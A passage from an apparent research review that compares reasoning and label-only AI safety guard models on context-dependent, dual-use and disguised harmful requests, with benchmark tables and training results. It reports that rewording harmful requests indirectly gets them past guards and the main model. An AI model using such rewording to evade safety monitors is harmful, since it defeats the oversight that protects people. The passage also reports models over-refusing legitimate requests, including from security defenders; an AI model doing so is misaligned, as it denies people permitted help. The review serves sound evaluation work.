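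The guards did differ on one test, which used a deliberately absurd policy that banned only ball sports. Most of the models were more than 95% accurate on a set of texts about sports and other harmless subjects. Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron Safety Guard did much worse, while Alloula and colleagues did not single out gpt-oss-safeguard for poor results. However, OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-safeguard specifically to apply written policies, and it is larger than the other two guards, so its advantage may have little to do with reasoning.

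The models did better with new facts than with new rules. In a separate set of 194 English prompts, the correct verdict depended on slang or events from after July 2024. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised average F1 by 6 points. Nemotron Safety Guard, a label-only guard, changed its verdicts most often when given extra information, so a guard of this kind can respond to context. But it also changed them most often when the information was irrelevant.

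### The same request from different people

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known dataset on how the safety of answering a request depends on who is asking and why. For each request that looks harmful, it describes one setting where answering would be safe and another where it would not.

The descriptions follow a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. *PrivaCI-Bench* (2025), a related benchmark, summarizes the theory as the claim that information should flow according to the norms of its context. For example, a doctor may share a patient's diagnosis with another doctor but not with the patient's employer. CASE-Bench applies the same idea to an AI system's answers.

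According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, the dataset pairs each of 450 requests with two contexts, and about 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations. Context had a statistically significant effect on their judgments. The dataset treats the majority's judgment as correct, so a vote of 11 to 10 counts the same as a unanimous one, and a guard that disagrees with a narrow majority may not be wrong.

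If the majority always judged a request safe in one setting and unsafe in the other, a guard that received only the request would be right half the time, however well it reasoned, because it would have to give the same verdict in both settings. The seven models on the Stanford page also received the setting, and their agreement with the majority ranged from 78% of the combinations for GPT-4o to 89% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

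All seven are general-purpose models from 2023 and 2024 with no separate reasoning stage. One of the three scoring methods took the verdict from token probabilities, much as ShieldGemma does, so large models can evidently use a described setting well without writing a rationale. It is less clear whether a guard with 7 or 8 billion parameters could do the same, because the results include no guard models and none of the papers on GuardReasoner, ThinkGuard and RSafe uses CASE-Bench.

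Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches between the models' judgments and people's in safe contexts, especially among commercial models, which sometimes refused requests that people thought were fine to answer. A reasoning guard might correct this by explaining why the context makes the request acceptable, but it might also reinforce the error by listing everything that could go wrong.

Small label-only guards may err in the other direction. Alloula and colleagues cite a 2025 study by In and colleagues, in which guards such as Llama Guard missed a very large share of unsafe cases when the verdict depended on the user's profile. For example, advice on cocktails could harm someone whose profile mentions a drinking problem. Llama Guard was not trained to use profiles, so a reasoning guard without such training could fail in the same way.

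*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for workplace AI agents, mentions a dataset called MTMCS-Bench that supplies earlier dialogue turns and images. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) points out that CASE-Bench assumes the context it supplies is verified and reliable. A hospital that checks its users' logins can give a guard that kind of context. On a public chatbot, the only evidence that a user is a nurse may be the user's own message, and the guard has to assess whether that message is reliable.

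## Do reasoning guards handle dual-use requests and hidden intent better?

Reasoning guards have a small and unstable advantage at best on dual-use requests and hidden intent. In the main test of mildly worded harmful requests, one reasoning guard caught more requests than any of three label-only guards, but its lead over the best of them disappeared at most other alarm thresholds. Training a label-only guard on suitable data improved its detection much more. Reasoning guards also don't reliably avoid false alarms on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

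### Why the words can't settle a dual-use request

When a locked-out tenant and a burglar ask about a door lock in the same words, a guard has to give both the same verdict. The best it can do is pick the verdict with the better expected outcome.

Let p be the share of people sending this message who would misuse the answer, H the harm from helping one of them, and B the cost of refusing a legitimate user. Blocking is better when pH > (1 − p)B, or equivalently when

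p > B / (B + H).

Suppose that refusing a tenant costs 1 unit and helping a burglar costs 20. The guard should then block once p passes 1/21, or about 5%. A chatbot can also give a limited answer, such as how to find a locksmith and what proof of residence to bring. Assume that this leaves a tenant with a cost of 0.4 and does a tenth of the harm when a burglar asks. The expected cost per request is then:

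| Assumed share of misuse | Full answer | Limited answer | Block | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.99 | Full answer |
| 10% | 2.00 | 0.56 | 0.90 | Limited answer |
| 30% | 6.00 | 0.88 | 0.70 | Block |

The first row might fit the plain question, and the last row might fit a version that adds that the owners are away until Sunday. The level of detail requested also changes H. An explanation of how such locks work in principle helps a burglar much less, and if H is only 2, blocking is the better choice only when p is above one third.

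Reasoning could help a guard notice the remark about the owners and estimate how much a given answer would add, but not determine how many burglars use a particular website. A guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" also can't choose a limited answer, so it has to leave that option to the main model.

Main models are unreliable on dual-use requests. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a benchmark of dual-use prompts, finds that models commonly give unsafe answers because they don't recognize the risk, or because they recognize it but still give too much detail. The same model can also answer one paraphrase of a prompt safely and another unsafely. A guard that checks prompts could help when the model misses the risk, but excessive detail only shows up in the response.

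### The same requests at three levels of bluntness

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, September 2026) tests how much a guard's verdict depends on wording. It uses 647 harmful requests from three public datasets: 193 from Aegis 2.0, 168 from HarmBench and 286 from StrongREJECT. Each request has an indirect version that only implies the aim, a direct version that states it plainly, and a blunt version that leaves nothing out. One of the three is the original, and a language model wrote the other two. Two human annotators checked 100 of these sets and judged that the versions asked for the same thing in 97% and 100% of them.

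Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma 4 31B, a Google chat model, and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. A guard is most useful for requests that the main model would answer.

Three of the four guards output only a label. The fourth, gpt-oss-safeguard, reasons about its policy before giving a verdict. Karne used the 120-billion-parameter version and gave it a policy modeled on Llama Guard's categories. Karne set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

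| Guard | Indirect versions flagged | Direct versions flagged | Blunt versions flagged | Caught among the 340 indirect requests Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 40% | 89% | 99% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 55% |

The reasoning guard did best on requests whose wording concealed their aim, and its verdicts depended least on how blunt a request was. Both results are what one would expect from a guard that infers a request's purpose. But it missed about a quarter of the blunt requests, while the label-only guards caught almost all of them.

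This odd result probably comes from the extreme scores that reasoning guards tend to give. The guard's 1% threshold was within a hundred-millionth of 1, so numerical noise decided some verdicts. When Karne repeated the run, between 17% and 25% of requests got a different verdict. The published figures are majority votes over three runs.

The lead over WildGuard also depends on the threshold. Gemma refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a milder one. The next table shows how many of these each guard let through at different limits on false positives:

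| Guard | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 338 | 330 | 321 | 309 | 294 | 272 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 344 | 302 | 245 | 164 | 103 | 85 |
| WildGuard | 298 | 221 | 177 | 133 | 80 | 39 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 323 | 238 | 162 | 112 | 108 | 108 |

The reasoning guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, beats WildGuard at only two of the six limits. Karne's main result at 1% is 153 rather than 162. At the two loosest limits, gpt-oss-safeguard actually flagged 4.0% and 7.2% of the harmless prompts. When Karne set the 1% limit on a different collection of real conversations, gpt-oss-safeguard let 270 requests through and WildGuard let through 258. WildGuard also caught more of the answered indirect requests from HarmBench, 64% to gpt-oss-safeguard's 57%.

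The guards differ in more than reasoning. gpt-oss-safeguard is about 15 times the size of the others, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark that catalogs guard models, lists a public training set for WildGuard but only "in-house data" for a smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. The guards also use different policies. With a policy modeled on WildGuard's categories, gpt-oss-safeguard let through 172 requests, almost the same as WildGuard's 177. Karne didn't test gpt-oss-safeguard with its reasoning switched off. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard are both label-only guards of similar size, yet they are 43 points apart on the answered indirect requests, a much larger gap than the 8 points by which WildGuard trails gpt-oss-safeguard.

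The study is also a better test of hidden intent than of dual use. In its example, a request for a plan to steal from an elderly woman becomes a question about a character in a story, which a novelist might sincerely ask, but the label still comes from the original request. Karne argues that the answers would serve a thief just as well, and two annotators rated nearly all of a sample of 200 answers harmful. But they compared each answer with the original request, without knowing that Gemma might have received a milder one. Their ratings are therefore evidence about H in the formula above, but not about p.

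### A label-only guard can learn to look past the wording

Karne also tested whether Qwen3Guard treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm. Karne measured the average difference between the guard's internal activations on blunt and indirect versions of requests, then added that difference to the activations while the guard read an indirect request. This raised the share of answered indirect requests that the guard flagged from 26% to 100%, even though the text was unchanged. Adding a difference measured only on harmless requests raised the share to 96%.

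If the guard has learned a bad shortcut, better training data might remove it. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the 647 requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma had answered 105 of those 197 in their indirect form. Every version of the guard output only labels and had its threshold reset to the 1% limit.

| Training data | Indirect harmful requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | Average recall on 24 other test sets |
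|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Original harmful requests, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |

When the training data included only harmful requests in indirect wording, the guard learned to associate indirect wording with harm and flagged 16% of harmless indirect requests. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings mostly fixed this, and the guard still caught 89% of the harmful ones. This is well above the 55% that gpt-oss-safeguard caught on the full set, but the same language model had rewritten both the training and test requests, so the guard was already trained on that style. The 11-point improvement on other test sets is a more cautious estimate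 of what the guard learned.

The remaining problem is false alarms on XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain alarming words. To reduce them, Karne added 1,350 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, taken from OR-Bench, to the training data for the last version in the table. False alarms fell by only about a point, and average recall on the other test sets fell back to 44%. Adding the same prompts to the version trained on the original wordings cut detection of indirect harmful requests from 42% to 4%. Karne's explanation is that people who disguise harmful requests write in much the same indirect style as OR-Bench's harmless prompts, so the guard learned to classify that style as harmless.

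Training on OR-Bench prompts could have taught RSafe the same thing, but Zheng and colleagues balanced them with harmful prompts, which may have prevented this.

Karne got better results by adding safe requests containing alarming words, again in three wordings, and penalizing the guard for changing its original scores on harmless text. This roughly halved the false alarms on XSTest, to 4.8%, while the guard still caught 88% of the indirect harmful requests.

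### DT-Guard learns about intent but doesn't write about it

In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe a guard they built at Ant Digital Technologies from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on written reasoning, but it outputs only three labels, in this order: the intent, the category of harm, and the safety verdict. The intent comes first so that the guard can use it when choosing the verdict.

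The training set has 811,897 prompts and responses selected from 1.9 million items in existing safety datasets. GLM-5.1, a large language model, wrote the reasoning and the labels. When its safety label disagreed with the original one, it labeled the item three more times. If those three answers were split, the item was labeled "borderline", as about 45,000 items were. If all three supported a new label, human experts decided whether to accept it.

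The intent labels are much cruder than their name suggests. "Normal" means a benign purpose or a safe response, "risky" means unsafe content without an attack technique, and "attack" means an unsafe prompt that uses one. Liu, Miao and colleagues point out that students, defenders and attackers may all ask about the same sensitive topic, but the labels don't distinguish defenders from students. For most items, the intent label nearly repeats the safety label.

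They then trained the guard in stages. After the first, the guard answered each training example three times. Examples it got wrong every time went into another round of supervised training with written reasoning, and those it got right only some of the time became pairs of better and worse answers. GuardReasoner and RSafe have no extra round for examples the guard keeps getting wrong.

The average F1 scores below cover ten prompt sets and seven response sets. Every version ran without writing any reasoning.

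| Version | Prompts | Responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intent labels, no reasoning in training | 85.5 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| Intent labels only | 86.3 | 84.8 | 85.6 |
| Intent labels, reasoning on every example | 83.1 | 82.4 | 82.8 |
| Intent labels, reasoning on half the examples | 84.0 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Intent labels, reasoning on all borderline examples and half the rest | 85.9 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
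| The same, plus retraining on persistent failures | 86.5 | 86.3 | 86.4 |
| The same, plus training on pairs of answers | 88.6 | 87.0 | 87.8 |

Training on reasoning throughout lowered the average by 2.8 points. Liu, Miao and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch, because this version had learned to write reasoning first and then had to answer without it. That seems likely, but even the half-and-half version did worse than the one trained without reasoning. Nvidia's dual-mode guard didn't have this problem on standard tests.

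Reasoning on borderline examples added 0.4 points over intent labels alone. The final stage added the most, 1.4 points, but the ablation didn't include a version trained on pairs of bare labels for comparison. It therefore shows that training on difficult examples helps, but not that the reasoning in them was necessary.

DT-Guard has no separate result for concealed intent either. Intent labels raised its average score on prompts by 0.8 points, and over half of that gain came from HarmBench. HarmBench is a poor test of concealment. Karne's 647 original requests included 168 from HarmBench, and the rewriting model classified only 14 of the 647 as indirect.

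The full DT-Guard leads the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard by 3.4 points on prompts, but the reported Qwen3Guard scores may be too low. Liu, Miao and colleagues say they gave each baseline its best setting on every test set, yet their Qwen3Guard scores for ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, 61.7 and 68.5, are far below those *RealGuard* reports under the loose reading. With the loose scores, Qwen3Guard's average would rise to about 88.6, the same as DT-Guard's. This is only a rough check because the two papers may have used different test samples.

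### False alarms on prompts that sound dangerous

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IntentionReasoner*, tested twelve existing guards on XSTest and OR-Bench. Their error rates, with the XSTest ones converted to counts, include these:

| Guard | XSTest: harmful missed (of 200) | XSTest: harmless flagged (of 250) | OR-Bench: harmful missed | OR-Bench: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B | 8 | 14 | 1.8% | 72.3% |
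| WildGuard | 17 | 3 | 0.8% | 75.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 36 | 7 | 16.9% | 18.7% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 30 | 51 | 41.5% | 26.4% |

GuardReasoner wrongly flagged nearly three-quarters of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, even though it reasons about each one. WildGuard, which doesn't reason, wrongly flagged a similar share. Most of GuardReasoner's training examples came from WildGuard's data, so it probably learned to treat the same kinds of prompts as harmful. Llama Guard 3 raised far fewer false alarms but missed more harm.

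These rates don't apply to ordinary traffic, which contains far fewer harmless prompts that look harmful. Some prompts that OR-Bench labels harmless may also be dual-use requests that a cautious operator would rather block.

A guard could avoid some of these errors by comparing innocent and harmful readings of a prompt. ARBITER, introduced in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), writes the strongest innocent reading, then the strongest harmful one, and then decides which the text supports better. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports that the version of ARBITER trained on WildGuard's data missed 6 harmful XSTest prompts and flagged 12 harmless ones. Its total of 18 errors is close to WildGuard's 20, and the main difference is that ARBITER missed fewer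 harmful prompts but raised more false alarms. Llama Guard 4 did considerably worse, and its precision and recall imply 45 misses and 17 false alarms.

Islam and colleagues then trained a second guard, LR-Guard, to imitate ARBITER's internal states without writing the two arguments. LR-Guard made 19 errors on XSTest and took half a second per prompt on an H100 chip, compared with almost ten seconds for ARBITER. The arguments may have helped in training, but a guard evidently doesn't have to write them out for each prompt to get this result.

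The 7-billion-parameter version of IntentionReasoner, the reasoning guard that Shen and colleagues built, has no false alarms on either test set. The scoring explains part of this, because a harmless prompt counts as a false alarm only if the guard gives it the most severe of its four labels, "completely harmful". In one of their examples, a user asks for tips on protecting privacy and not being tracked by the authorities. The original dataset labels this harmless, and IntentionReasoner calls it "borderline harmful". The other guards would have lost credit for calling it "harmful". Shen and colleagues also trained IntentionReasoner on 39,330 OR-Bench prompts.

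The middle labels are still a sensible idea. IntentionReasoner removes the risky part of a borderline request and passes the rewritten version to the main model, which is one way to give the limited answer from the lock example. The rewriting can fail by leaving the risk in or by removing what a legitimate user needed.

At the 1% threshold in Karne's study, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 4.0% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts (about ten), compared with 1.6% for Llama Guard 3, 0.4% for Qwen3Guard and none for WildGuard. The reasoning guard detected more of the mildly worded requests, but it also raised a few more false alarms on harmless prompts with alarming words.

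The results on XSTest responses conflict. In Zheng and colleagues' test, RSafe and GuardReasoner both scored lower than Llama Guard 3, and RSafe's scores imply roughly 35 more false alarms. *RealGuard* used its own sample and found that GuardReasoner did better, with an F1 of 93.0 compared with 90.4 for Llama Guard 3.

### Biology and cybersecurity

Dual-use requests are common in specialist fields because researchers and defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. The available tests mostly measure main models, AI agents or whole systems, and don't compare reasoning guards with label-only ones.

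*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tests AI agents on routine biology tasks and on tasks that conceal a threat. Agents that could reason about the biological details sometimes found threats that simpler filters had let through. This is the most direct evidence that reasoning helps in a specialist field, but it is limited because the AI providers' own filters blocked so many requests that only a fraction of the runs reached the agents. Many routine tasks were also refused. Refusal rates varied widely between providers, which the paper interprets as disagreement about how much research is worth giving up for safety.

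Cybersecurity has a similar problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) finds that chat models refuse legitimate requests from people who defend computer systems, and that explicitly saying the work is authorized doesn't help as one would expect. It recommends judging requests by their meaning and more of the conversation instead of by keywords. A reasoning guard could do this in principle, but a claim of authorization is as hard to check as a user's claim to be a nurse.

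Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, tested a biology safeguard at three levels of strictness. The middle level gave the best balance, with a recall of 60%, a precision of 90% and a false-positive rate of 6.7%. Those figures imply that the test had about as many harmful prompts as harmless ones. On a research service where 1 request in 100 is harmful, the safeguard's precision would fall to about 8%, so roughly 11 of every 12 flagged requests would be legitimate.
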